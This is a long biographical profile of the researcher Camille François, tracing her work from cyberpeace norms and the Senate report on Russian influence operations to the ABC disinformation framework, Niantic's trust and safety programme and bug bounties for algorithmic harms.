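# Camille François: A Career from Cyber Conflict Research to Open-Source AI Safety Tools

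## How did Camille François come to study cyber conflict?

Camille François is a French researcher and technology executive who works on online abuse and conflict. She is a professor of practice at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) and the founding president of ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety software, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. She has also held senior posts at Google, at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and at Niantic, which makes augmented-reality games.

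Two terms recur throughout her career. Trust and safety is the work of preventing, finding and handling abuse on online services, from spam to child exploitation. For example, software may flag an account that sends one message to thousands of strangers. An investigator then looks for the same person's other accounts, a reviewer checks the messages against the service's rules, and the service deletes them or suspends the sender. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists AI-generated child sexual abuse material and autonomous scams among today's threats. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Its operators don't need to break into computers, since they can open ordinary accounts and pose as local citizens.

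François came to both from cyber conflict, the use of computer networks by states to spy on, disrupt or attack their rivals and critics.

### Education and first posts

François took her bachelor's degree at Sciences Po, a political science university in Paris, spent a year as a visiting student at Princeton, and studied law at Paris II. Her early work in France was mostly political. According to *A Roadmap to Cyberpeace* (2014), a notice from the Berkman Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, she spent two years as a legislative aide in Parliament, worked on national and local campaigns, and took part in a study of religious politics in the French suburbs for the think tank Institut Montaigne. She also sat on the board of Students for Free Culture, part of a movement for looser copyright and freely shared software and art, and created its French chapter. She co-founded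 two start-ups in Paris, and for Google in Europe she managed market research and followed policy and privacy trends.

In 2013 she completed a master's degree in international affairs at Columbia, specialising in international security policy, and won first place for the university in the Atlantic Council's Cyber 9/12 challenge, a cyber policy competition. She also held a Fulbright fellowship, a US government exchange grant, but her biographies give no year for it or for the Google job. She became a visiting scholar at Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which used that title for her in *Visiting Scholar Camille Francois for Scientific American*. She organised an expert workshop on privacy in cyberspace for DARPA, the US defence research agency, at its headquarters. According to Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference, she also advised the US government on security in the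 Sahel. The details of the DARPA and Sahel work and the prize come from biographical notes of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves.

Those notes differ on the subject of her other master's degree, from Sciences Po. In 2014, both the Berkman Center and Cyber Dialogue described it as international public management. By September 2015, the Berkman Center's *The Mozilla Delphi Cybersecurity Study* (2015) listed it as human rights, as Columbia SIPA's *Camille François MIA '13* does now. It has also been described as public affairs. Each biography lists only one master's from Sciences Po, so these are probably names for the same degree. International public management may be the formal title, since that description dates from closer to her studies, and human rights may have been her field within the degree. Only the university's records could confirm this.

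François was a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center (then called the Berkman Center) from 2013 to 2015 and remains an affiliate, according to the center. She also held a fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project in the same period, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Camille François*. At Berkman, she worked on surveillance, cybersecurity and the policy questions that drones and self-driving cars raise. Her main project there was an idea she called cyberpeace.

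### The cyberpeace argument

François first used "cyberpeace" to mean the norms that should govern what states do in computer networks outside armed conflict. She approached the subject through the field's vocabulary in *What Is War in the Digital Realm*, an essay published on Scientific American's blog network on 26 November 2013. The essay traced the word "cyberspace" from William Gibson's science fiction of the 1980s into politics. She distinguished a space, which is an abstraction such as the sum of people's online conversations, from a place, which has borders, rules and rulers. Anyone who calls cyberspace a place, she argued, has therefore taken a political position on who should rule it. She thought talk of cyberwar did this by putting cyberspace beside land, sea, air and outer space as another zone of combat. She granted that attacks were real and that power plants and air traffic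 control needed protection, but she objected that "cyberwar", though presented as a description of those dangers, was in fact a proposal for "new actors to rule" the network. She ended the essay by asking what cyberpeace would look like.

In a talk at the Berkman Center on 11 March 2014, François argued that states needed guidelines to separate their wartime activities in networks from their peacetime ones, with a clear legal framework for the operations. As an example of how the two blurred, she cited the relationship between the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence at all times, and US Cyber Command, a military command. In a blog post that month, *Harvard International Law Journal Symposium* (2014), she listed crime, terrorism, espionage and war as categories that blurred online, and wrote that democracy was at stake in telling them apart.

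The distinction matters because a state's legal powers differ greatly between war and peace, as a human rights lawyer explained in *Why Should We Worry About the Militarization of Cyberspace?*. In armed conflict, a state may destroy and kill for military advantage, within limits. In peacetime, its officers need a specific law authorizing their actions, may use force only as a last resort, and must prove their case before an independent court. Most of what people call cyberattacks (espionage, identity theft, defaced websites, economic damage) falls under the peacetime rules. Calling these events war makes it easier to assign them to the military and to excuse mistakes and overreactions that are tolerated in war.

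François gave her fullest account of the idea years later, in an interview with Christopher Ankersen for the Cambridge University Press volume *Cyber Peace* (François and Ankersen, 2022). She had begun with two bodies of writing. One left no room for state power online, following John Perry Barlow, the digital rights campaigner whose 1996 declaration told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. The other was military theory, in which state power operated everywhere online, in war and peace. She found nothing in between on what a democratic state may properly do in networks in peacetime. Her own background combined free-culture activism with a security degree and DARPA work. Around 2013 she and a colleague brought together the directors of the Berkman Center and those of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. She said the two groups agreed on a good deal but expressed it in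 "radically different languages".

François argued against treating cyber conflict as war, first because peace is much more common than war and the major incidents of recent years happened in peacetime. Yet governments had worked out the wartime use of cyber power in minute detail and barely addressed its peacetime use. She also argued that how people define cybersecurity affects what they defend. Before the 2016 US election, both Washington and Silicon Valley left foreign influence operations out of their definitions. As a result, François said, technology companies had whole teams watching for threats but no one responsible for detecting the Russian campaign. Thinking in terms of war also biases the response to incidents. When asked to name the biggest threat to cyberpeace, she chose the habit of answering every incident with offensive measures.

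François linked cyber conflict to democracy and human rights because state hackers in peacetime target members of parliament, journalists and activists, whose rights are barely considered in a doctrine written for combat. She noted that the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, covers operations below the threshold of armed conflict, yet its chapter on human rights is much shorter than its chapter on the law of the sea. Civil society groups also had little part in such discussions. She said democratic societies should openly debate the use of cyber power in peacetime, which they cannot do while the only developed concepts are military ones.

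As for the norms themselves, by the time of the interview she had widened her definition to cover conduct "both below and above the threshold of armed conflict". She offered no list of forbidden operations. What she did offer was a set of demands about process and protection:

- States should weigh the effect on human rights before they use cyber power.
- Companies and civil society should have seats wherever states negotiate rules.
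- Governments should regulate firms that sell hacking tools, such as the Israeli company NSO Group.
- Someone should protect and inform the individuals whom states target.

Her favourite example of the last was a warning that Google introduced in Gmail about ten years before the interview. Google showed it to users its security team believed were targets of state-sponsored hackers. She had worked on these warnings, and Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft adopted their own versions.

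One objection is that states will ignore peacetime norms whenever it suits them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the legal scholar Eichensehr (2022) acknowledged that international rules do not necessarily restrain behaviour directly. The ban on invading a neighbour did not stop Russia, and a norm on hacking looks even weaker because intruders can hide who they are. Discussing the SolarWinds breach, François observed that experts could not agree on what counted as an attack.

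Ankersen never put this objection to her directly, but he came closest when he asked whether countries that are not democracies would always be "the others" in her scheme. According to François and Ankersen, she answered that she had started from the American and French approaches and wanted democracies to have a positive idea of how they would use this power outside war. On that reading, the norms are limits that a democracy sets for itself, and they still matter if Moscow ignores them, much as the police must respect a suspect's rights whatever the suspect has done. This position is coherent, but it gives a democracy no reason to expect restraint from anyone else. The defensive half of her programme is stronger, because a warning to a journalist works whether or not the attacker accepts any norm.

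Ankersen asked a harder question, which was whether Google would warn someone targeted by the NSA or the FBI. François described what she had learned from interviewing people who had received the warnings. She did not address the point about American agencies, which is a real gap in a theory about how democracies should behave.

Later scholars have made the same complaint about the language of war. Peace Science Digest's *Building Peace in Cyberspace* summarises a 2021 article by Burton and Christou, who argue that talk of cyberwar has justified militarising the internet and raised tensions among powerful countries. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) traces the analogy to two RAND Corporation analysts who declared in 1993 that "cyberwar is coming". By contrast, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) classes a cyberattack as warfare if political actors carry it out for a political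 goal and it causes violence. François could accept that test, since most of the peacetime incidents that concern her would not count as war under it.

### The Mozilla Delphi study

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, supported a panel on cyberpeace that François joined at the 2014 RightsCon conference. Then in June, a year after Edward Snowden's first leaks about NSA surveillance, Mozilla's *Ensuring a More Secure Internet* (2014) announced a "Delphi" study to find out what specialists would agree on in cybersecurity policy. François worked with Mozilla for several months to organise it.

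A Delphi study gathers expert judgement in rounds. The experts comment and vote separately, then respond to the facilitators' summary of the arguments and vote again. Participants use pseudonyms, so a junior academic can contradict a general without either knowing who the other is, and nobody has to defend an employer's position. Mozilla's *Netpolicy/Cybersecurity Delphi* explains that the organisers drew up the first list of topics from existing literature and let participants add their own. Mozilla hoped to recruit 50 people and ended up with 32, from universities, civil liberties groups, government and the military, security and the technology industry.

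Mozilla's *Experts develop cybersecurity recommendations* (July 2015) reported that the panel produced 36 proposals for government action and ranked its top choices by desirability and feasibility. Information sharing, protection of critical infrastructure and wider use of encryption, all familiar subjects of debate in Washington, scored high on desirability, but the experts thought them hard to achieve. More funding for the security of free and open-source software stood out on both measures. Anyone may copy and reuse such software, and companies build it into many products. Mozilla cited Heartbleed, Shellshock and Poodle, three serious flaws that came to light in 2014, as evidence of the need.

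Human rights-based norms for how governments and companies behave in cyberspace also scored well on both measures, and every segment of the panel backed them. Mozilla called this unexpected. For François, it meant that a mixed group of specialists thought something close to cyberpeace was practicable. The final report, *Mozilla Cybersecurity Delphi 1.0* (François, Riley and colleagues, 2015), also favoured automating encryption over teaching consumers to use it. According to Mozilla, the participants settled on a technical core for the definition of cybersecurity, the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but also wanted human rights and economics considered.

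These rankings reflect the opinions of 32 people whom Mozilla chose. Mozilla makes open-source software, which may partly explain the panel's enthusiasm for funding it. The study is better evidence of which ideas could win support across professions than of which would most improve security.

### France's first open government plan

While the Mozilla study was under way, François advised the French government office preparing the country's first national plan for open government. Her biographies describe the job differently. Stanford HAI's *Camille Francois* describes her as special adviser to France's chief technology officer in the Prime Minister's office, working on the country's first open government roadmap. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Camille Francois* lists her as an adviser to the chief data officer. Another account places her at Etalab for several months.

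These descriptions are consistent. Etalab was the state's open data team. According to OpenDataFrance's *Les acteurs publics nationaux de l’ouverture des données*, it belonged to the directorate for the state's digital systems, within the Prime Minister's services, and served as the secretariat of the chief data officer, a post the government created in September 2014. Etalab was also responsible for developing the plan and coordinating the ministries that would carry it out, but it had little legal power to compel them, according to the Open Government Partnership's *France End of Term Report 2015 2017* (2018). France had joined the Open Government Partnership, an international group of governments that pledge greater transparency, in April 2014.

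The French government published the plan on 16 July 2015, after a public consultation and twelve days before the Mozilla results. *For a Transparent and Collaborative Government* (2015) contains 26 commitments, including publishing local authorities' accounts, identifying the real owners of companies and opening up climate data. The government also committed to opening up the calculation models and simulators that the administration uses, and to turning the state's technological resources into an open platform. President François Hollande and the minister Clotilde Valter signed the opening texts. Camille François's contribution is harder to establish. All her biographies mention that she worked on open government policy in the Prime Minister's services, but none links her to a particular commitment, and "special adviser" could mean anything from drafting to occasional advice.

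She then continued her cyberpeace research as a fellow in the Cybersecurity Initiative at New America, a Washington think tank. According to New America, she was by then also principal researcher at Jigsaw, Google's unit for global security problems, where her work included protecting civil society from state-sponsored attacks.

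## What did she do at Google Jigsaw and Graphika?

François worked at Jigsaw and then at Graphika from the mid-2010s until 2021. Her biographies don't say when she started either job, but she joined Jigsaw after advising the French government. By December 2018, when she co-wrote a report for the US Senate, she was Graphika's research and analysis director, and by June 2019 she was its chief innovation officer. She left for Niantic in 2021 and later chaired Graphika's advisory board, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

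### Research at Jigsaw

According to New America, François led a research programme at Jigsaw on state-sponsored threats to civil society, violent extremism, new forms of political propaganda and fairness in machine learning. The programme was meant to study these problems and to design and carry out interventions.

One subject was "patriotic trolling", government-backed harassment carried out by a network of accounts. A journalist who exposes corruption, for example, may receive thousands of insults and threats from what look like angry fellow citizens. The attackers need no malware. Each message may look like the work of one rude stranger, so a moderator who reads the messages one at a time will probably miss the state's role. In a biography of François, Aspen Digital lists her among the first people to document the practice. The subject suited her because the attackers were states and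 the victims were the people she thought theories of cyber conflict neglected.

Aspen Digital also credits her with leading "a novel approach" to countering violent extremist narratives at Google. The fairness work concerned the risk that automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Her biographies include no results from either project, so both are hard to judge.

Her interviews with people who had worked as paid trolls are better documented. CNBC reported on them after she had left Google, in *This former Google exec talked to the social media trolls* (January 2019). She wanted to learn how the trolls worked so that engineers could improve the systems that detect influence campaigns. She promised them anonymity. Their experiences and opinions varied, but most had eventually grown concerned about what they were doing. Some had thought the job was legitimate when they took it, but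 it turned into something more sinister.

François also told CNBC that some of the most successful trolls had the longest-standing identities. According to *This former Google exec talked to the social media trolls*, several people or whole teams had probably run some of these accounts, a few of which dated back about a decade. An old account with a consistent personality is harder to spot than a new one. The interviews help show how people enter this work, but they are weaker evidence of how trolls in general feel about it, because those who agree to talk to a researcher may well be the ones with regrets.

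### How Graphika maps a network

John Kelly, a social scientist, founded Graphika in 2013 on technology he had invented, which combines social network analysis, content analysis and statistics. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers' existing methods for catching individual bots can miss a state campaign that uses thousands of accounts over many years. To address this, Graphika studied the relationships among accounts.

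An analyst draws each account as a point and each interaction, such as one account mentioning another, as a line. A layout algorithm then moves accounts with many links between them close together and the rest farther apart. Communities appear as clusters, and the analyst reads their posts to work out who the members are or claim to be.

Football fans and real activists also talk mostly among themselves, so a cluster doesn't prove coordination. The analyst has to find something that independent people would be unlikely to share. *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, which François wrote for the Senate with Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, maps the mentions among 3,841 Twitter accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company that ran fake accounts aimed at Americans around the 2016 election. Of these, 2,648 had a link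 to at least one other, and they formed "teams" that matched their invented identities. For instance, accounts posing as conservatives mostly mentioned other fake conservatives. Yet some of the teams aimed at liberals and at conservatives used the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so supposed political enemies were working from the same place.

The team also studied the timing of posts by measuring how much of each hashtag's use fell within a single burst. IRA accounts aimed at conservatives used both #Fukushima2015 and #MAGA more than 10,000 times. All the uses of #Fukushima2015 fell in its peak period, which suggests an operation around one event, real or invented. Less than a tenth of the uses of #MAGA fell in its peak period, which suggests a long effort to blend into an existing conversation.

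Twitter had already identified all these accounts as the IRA's, so the map showed how the operation was organised. Finding an unknown network is harder, especially for outsiders, who can see mentions and hashtags but not IP addresses.

### The Senate report

Facebook, Twitter and Google gave their records of IRA activity to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, though the companies' contributions were very uneven. The Oxford and Graphika researchers studied the records for seven months under a non-disclosure agreement, and used public data and advertisements that the House Intelligence Committee had released.

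| Platform | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 67,502 unpaid posts on 81 pages, plus 3,393 advertisements for Facebook and Instagram | 2015–2017 |
| Instagram | 116,205 unpaid posts from 133 accounts | 2015–2017 |
| Twitter | 8,489,989 posts from 3,822 accounts | 2009–2018 |
| Google | 655 advertisements and 228 YouTube videos, with almost no accompanying data | 2014–2018 for YouTube |

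Howard and colleagues found that the IRA began using Twitter in 2009, posting in Russian for a Russian audience. English-language accounts aimed at Americans appeared in 2013, and their activity rose steeply at the end of 2014. The decade-old identities François described to CNBC were therefore probably not focused on American politics for the whole decade.

The IRA tailored its messages to each group. It urged conservatives to support Donald Trump and told African Americans that boycotting the election was the best way to advance their cause. It aimed more advertisements at African Americans than at any other group. The 2,855 advertisements that targeted a single group cost about $74,000 in total. Advertising was a smaller part of the campaign than unpaid posts, which drew far more engagement. Facebook users shared the IRA's posts almost 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million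 times, and 20 pages received over 99% of that engagement. Its Instagram posts drew almost 185 million likes.

These figures count actions, so one person who shares a hundred posts is counted a hundred times. The report's summary says that over 30 million *users* shared IRA posts, but its methods section correctly warns that Facebook's data cannot separate unique users.

Exposure did not stop the IRA, whose posting rose by 238% on Instagram, 59% on Facebook and 52% on Twitter in the six months after the 2016 election. Suspension from one platform did not end a campaign either. After Facebook closed the page of Black Matters US, a fake activist group, in August 2016, the operators opened another within days. They also bought Google advertisements for the group's website and used its Twitter account to accuse Facebook of "supporting white supremacy".

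A second team examined the operation for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which identified the team's leader as Renée DiResta, research director at the security company New Knowledge. New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report* (2018) put the IRA's reach at 126 million people on Facebook and over 20 million on Instagram. Reach is a much looser measure than likes or shares because it can include people who scroll past a post.

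Sources differ on whether François testified to the Senate committee. The report's author notes mention testimony to the committee by Kelly but not by her, and the Berkman Klein Center says only that she investigated on the committee's behalf. The transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020) confirms that she did testify to a House science subcommittee, on 26 September 2019. Confusion between the two committees may explain the difference.

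At the House hearing, most of the questions concerned deepfakes, but François said the most sophisticated operators she had seen tended to use authentic material against their targets. She also worried about the market in disinformation for hire, where a political campaign could rent a troll farm or buy a network of bots. Her written evidence, *Statement of Camille Francois and Ben Nimmo* (Francois and Nimmo, 2019), described gaps in the Senate data. The companies had released little or nothing about the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which had more money than the IRA and could also hack and leak documents. No one had published data on the scale of the private messages that Russian operators sent to activists, journalists and campaign staff. Platforms might also have deleted the most hateful posts before anyone began looking for Russian activity.

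### The ABC framework

Six days before the hearing, François published the scheme she is best known for. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), a paper for a transatlantic working group on content moderation and free expression, divided online deception into actors, behaviour and content. She thought different people were paying attention to each. The American public worried about who was a Russian troll, technology companies looked for accounts that behaved deceptively, and governments tried to regulate what people posted. Different people also hold different parts of the evidence.

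| | Question | Typical evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who is knowingly running the campaign, and are they hiding their identity? | Account registration details, IP addresses, intelligence on known groups | Mainly platforms and governments |
| Behaviour | Are a few people using tricks to look like many? | Bots, paid engagement, fake accounts working together | Mainly platforms; outside researchers see part of it |
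| Content | Is the material itself harmful or manipulated? | Posts, images and videos | Any user |

The fake local news accounts in the Senate data show why content alone is a poor test. Howard and colleagues found a group of IRA accounts that imitated non-partisan local outlets and averaged 14,097 tweets each, over four times the output of the next most productive group. If one of these accounts posted only accurate headlines about road closures and baseball scores, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. But the account would still fail on behaviour, because it poses as a local newsroom and belongs to a coordinated set, and on actor, because a Russian company secretly runs it. Readers see only the headlines, whereas Twitter can also see that an account uses a Russian phone carrier or a St Petersburg IP address. By the time the operators want to post something divisive, they may have a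 large audience that trusts the account.

In other cases, the answers come years apart. François described a September 2014 hoax in which Twitter accounts used fake images and a website to spread news of a toxic chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon established that the content was false. Investigators later found that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a local panic. The platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the IRA was responsible.

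François argued that each part of the problem needs its own remedy. Cybersecurity teams are suited to tracking hostile actors, consumer protection law may suit deceptive behaviour, and moderators should handle content. She was wary of governments focusing on content, because they struggle to define harmful speech and human rights law protects much of the speech they dislike. She also saw a risk in acting against behaviour, since platforms can suspend sincere users by mistake, especially during elections. She wanted platforms to publish their rules, notify affected users and explain whether they could appeal.

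The actor and behaviour tests are fairer to unpopular opinions, but the public has to take the platform's word for the result. François recognised this and called the information gap between platforms and everyone else "immense". She proposed giving researchers access to data, but told Congress that a system offering both access and privacy was still very far off.

Aspen Digital credits the framework with influencing how major platforms moderate content. It gave people a convenient vocabulary, but some of those moderation practices predated it. By her own account, Facebook was removing accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018, and in April of that year it removed IRA pages solely because of who controlled them. The framework also doesn't cover whether a campaign worked. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect to the same three categories,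 making ABCDE.

### Investigations beyond the IRA

Graphika published many investigations, and François's part in most of them is unclear. She discussed one, on the Philippines, in her ABC paper. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts there, saying it did so because of the use of fake accounts and not because of what they posted. Graphika's follow-up analysis found that the posts also contained hate speech and photographs doctored to show politicians in wheelchairs, which encouraged voters to doubt the candidates' health.

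François and Nimmo also told Congress that their team had documented a Russian operation on more than 30 platforms. They saw this as part of a wider shift in which operators moved to smaller services as the large companies improved their defences. The smaller services lacked the means, and sometimes the will, to respond.

### Why the United States missed the 2016 operation

François returned to the failure of 2016 in *The strategic surprise of Russian information operations on social media in 2016* (Francois and Lin, 2021), an article she wrote with the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin. A French version had appeared in the geopolitics journal Hérodote in 2020. The US government and the security industry had spent years preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and military forces. Francois and Lin blame the failure on a "technocentric" idea of cybersecurity. If security means protecting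 machines and networks, a Russian who opens an ordinary account and pretends to be a Texan doesn't count as an attacker.

Evidence from Facebook fits this explanation. In an April 2017 white paper, which François quoted in her ABC paper, the company acknowledged that it had needed to expand its security work beyond hacking, malware, spam and fraud to cover the manipulation of civic debate.

François and Lin propose combining three fields that each conceive of cyberspace differently: the study of cyber conflict, the study of the internet and society, and human rights research on how states control information. They conclude that the government and the platforms made great tactical progress after 2017, but that there was still no proper theory of these operations.

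The diagnosis is convincing about what security teams were looking for, but it doesn't explain everything. According to François and Nimmo, IRA staff registered a Twitter account to a Russian mobile number and claimed it was an unofficial outlet of the Tennessee Republican Party. The real party complained three times, but the account stayed up. Twitter could have investigated this without a new theory of cyberspace. Outside researchers had also raised the alarm, and the people who could have acted ignored them.

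### Did the posts work, and did the response go too far?

The Senate report documents what the IRA did and how users responded on the platforms, but it does not establish that the posts changed anyone's beliefs or vote. Howard and colleagues wrote that they needed more research to say whether the campaigns had an effect in the targeted states. François likewise told the House that impact was very difficult to measure, since who follows an account matters more than how many do. Her written statement with Nimmo was less careful. It treated the growing number of operations as "ample evidence" that the methods work, when the growth mostly shows that the operators, or their clients, believe the methods work.

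Research on persuasion gives some reason for doubt. Le Rubicon's *Mythes et limites de l'influence sur les réseaux sociaux* (2025) cites a 2000 paper by Deffuant and colleagues, who concluded that an average person adjusts an opinion only when the opposing view is not too far from their own. If so, a troll will rarely turn a committed Democrat into a Trump supporter. But the IRA mostly appealed to each group's existing views. It could have hardened opinions or persuaded disillusioned voters to stay home without converting anybody, and counts of likes and shares don't show whether it did.

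The response to such campaigns became a political dispute. House Republicans charged that election-research partnerships, including one to which Graphika belonged, had encouraged platforms to censor Americans. At a hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2023), subcommittee chairman Dan Bishop spoke of a government-sponsored "censorship laundering enterprise". The phrase implies that officials, whom the First Amendment forbids to suppress lawful speech, got researchers and companies to do it for them. Nina Jankowicz, who had directed the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board, rejected this account, telling a House subcommittee that the "Censorship Industrial Complex" was "a fiction" (*Statement of Nina Jankowicz*, 2025). She was speaking for herself, not for Graphika.

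Whether such cooperation was acceptable depends largely on whether platforms were free to ignore what officials and researchers sent them, and on whether the reports concerned foreign deception or Americans' opinions. Both sides can find support in François's work. She warned in 2019 that regulating content threatened free expression, and she wanted more scrutiny of takedowns. But she also praised researchers, platforms and public agencies for working "hand in hand" against Russian operations in the 2018 midterms, the kind of cooperation that critics distrust. Her framework sensibly limits action to hidden foreign operators and fake accounts, leaving sincere citizens alone even when they repeat the same message. Outsiders need to see the evidence behind each report to check whether a partnership kept to that limit.

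In 2019, before this dispute, TIME named François to its 100 Next list, and MIT Technology Review named her, at 30, one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 for using data science to detect disinformation and organised harassment. MIT Technology Review also noted her view that the public needed better data and models to counter manipulation without accidentally silencing genuine voices.

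## How did she move from industry to Columbia and AI?

On 17 November 2021, Niantic announced François as its first global director of trust and safety. The company is best known for Pokémon GO, a phone game that sends players outdoors to find digital creatures overlaid on their surroundings. Schaefer (2021), in *Welcoming Camille Francois to Niantic*, wrote that François would work with the product, engineering, legal, security and design teams. Her title later became senior director. She was still at Niantic in September 2023 and joined Columbia's full-time faculty in 2024, but her biographies don't give the date she left the company.

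### Safety in a game played outdoors

Moderators at a social network mostly judge what people post, but Niantic's players also meet in parks and at organised events, and the company's servers don't record what they say to each other in person. Niantic let players report "inappropriate behavior in real life" as well as cheating and abuse in its chat and forums.

*Our Approach To Safety* (François, 2023) described Niantic's rules, which covered the three categories in her ABC framework: actors such as terrorist organisations, behaviour such as cheating or harassment at a live event, and content such as violent threats. Players who cheated faced escalating penalties under a "three strikes" policy. For the worst harms, Niantic removed people from its products and sometimes referred them to the authorities.

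Her team did much of its work before a product's release, joining designers early to look for risks, a practice known as safety by design. It also ran red team exercises on Campfire, an app that helps players organise and meet. In these exercises, people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. For example, a red team might check whether a stranger could use the app to follow a player from place to place. François acknowledged that the method wasn't foolproof. By September 2023, the team was red-teaming several generative AI features that Niantic might add to its products.

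Niantic relied heavily on other organisations' technology to detect abuse. It checked text, player names and images with safety classifiers, models that label whether content breaks a set of rules, from Microsoft, Google and CleanSpeak. Software from the nonprofit Thorn searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). To find known images, the software used perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short code that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses it. It then compared that code with the codes of images already identified. New images have no match, so the software also had to estimate whether they showed abuse. In 2022 Niantic became the first gaming company to join the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share such codes for violent extremist material.

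François's post is good evidence of how she organised the work, but it contains no figures on reports, errors or appeals from which to judge how safe the players were. The business now operates as Scopely Explore, whose *Our Commitment to Safety* still lists safety by design first among its practices.

### Bug bounties for algorithmic harms

François had led research on fairness in machine learning at Jigsaw, but her first well-documented work on harm from AI systems was for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. She led its Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project with Joy Buolamwini and Sasha Costanza-Chock. The work began before she joined Niantic. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded it under an earlier name, the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty. Biometric Update's *Use bug bounty to tackle biometric algorithm bias* covered Deborah Raji's presentation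 of its research in March 2021. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *The CRASH Project*, the project aimed to explore bug bounties, audits, education and other ways to build less harmful systems.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a system. Typically, a company publishes a list of products that hackers may test and the rewards it will pay. For instance, a hacker who finds a way to read strangers' messages reports it privately, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The company reproduces the attack, repairs the software and pays according to how serious the flaw was. This way, it learns of the problem before criminals exploit it. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense use such programmes.

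Twitter tried the same approach on the algorithm that cropped users' photographs for previews, which critics suspected of bias. Bias is harder to demonstrate than a security flaw. A hacker can prove a security flaw by reading the messages, but one photograph with a Black woman's face cropped out proves little, since any cropping algorithm makes mistakes. The person reporting the problem has to test many comparable photographs and show that the algorithm favours one group. Someone must then decide whether the difference is large enough to count as harm, and engineers have no special authority on that question. A patch may not be enough to fix the problem, and the company might have to retrain the model or stop using it. The people harmed may also be unable to test the system, since job applicants rejected by screening software, for example, usually see only the rejection.

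François and four co-authors (Josh Kenway, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini) examined these difficulties in a January 2022 report. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022) describes how they interviewed practitioners, reviewed the literature and did a case study of Twitter's pilot. The interviewees included the chief executive and chief technology officer of HackerOne and the researchers who ran the Hack the Pentagon programme. They found that a few companies had already extended bounties beyond security, but that no clear best practice had emerged. Google and Facebook had set up bounties for misuse of data, and Rockstar Games for mistakes by the algorithms that flag cheats in its games.

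Their recommendations were:

- Companies should prepare their bounty programmes to handle social harms.
- They should treat bounties as one part of a product's whole life cycle, and have people and procedures to rank, assess and act on the reports.
- The field should develop shared tools and teaching materials, and welcome people from outside computer science, including community advocates.
- Organisers should recruit diverse participants and pay them fairly.
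- Outside researchers should have more protection when they test systems, and the public should get some form of disclosure.

The last of these differs most from ordinary practice. Companies usually have the right to keep a bounty report secret, and the Algorithmic Justice League notes that the platforms' business models incline them to favour the companies. Temporary secrecy makes sense for a security hole because publishing it could help attackers. But when a hiring algorithm discriminates, secrecy mainly keeps rejected applicants from learning that they have grounds for complaint.

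Pay is another weak point, since someone can search for weeks and earn nothing if they find nothing. Columbia University launched the report alongside a study by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens. They drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, and warned against relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems. Francois and Costanza-Chock (2022) presented the report's conclusions to security specialists that February in *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, arguing that bounties are neither a superficial fix nor a complete one.

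Columbia SIPA describes François as among the first to apply red teaming and bug bounties to online harms. Several companies had experimented with such bounties before her report appeared. She and her co-authors systematically described what would have to change for the method to work. They did not show that bounties reduce harm, and voluntary bounties still don't cover companies that refuse to offer them.

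### The French metaverse inquiry

On 14 February 2022, the French ministers responsible for the economy, culture and digital affairs commissioned a study of the metaverse, a fashionable subject since Facebook's marketing campaign the year before. They gave the job to François, the lawyer Adrien Basdevant and Rémi Ronfard, a researcher at Inria, France's national computer science institute. The three consulted more than 80 people, finished in July and published their report in October. The culture ministry presented them as equal co-authors, although François's biographies often say she led the inquiry.

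*Mission exploratoire sur les métavers* (Basdevant, François and Ronfard, 2022) defined metaverses as 3D virtual worlds that are immersive, shared, persistent and in real time. The definition made headsets, avatars and blockchains optional, and it kept the subject separate from both Meta's products and the cryptocurrency business.

Most of their ten proposals concerned industry, culture and research. They suggested a public-private consortium to create immersive projects around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and public contracts for partnerships between French technology firms and cultural institutions. They also wanted a research institute for the immersive arts, modelled on Ircam, the Paris centre for music and acoustics. They urged the government to start adapting European rules on privacy, online platforms and digital markets, and to invest in tools for detecting offences and collecting tax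 in virtual worlds.

In the proposal closest to François's later work, Basdevant and colleagues wanted the state to provide open, trusted and free infrastructure, such as geographic data and a secure identity service, that many competing metaverses could rely on. They thought South Korea's plan to offer public services inside virtual worlds would be a mistake in France, where they saw no demand for it.

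They expected harassment, disinformation and radicalisation to carry over from social networks to the metaverse, but complained that many studies stopped at this observation. Augmented reality, for example, adds invisible digital layers to shared places, which creates new opportunities for intrusive advertising and other abuse.

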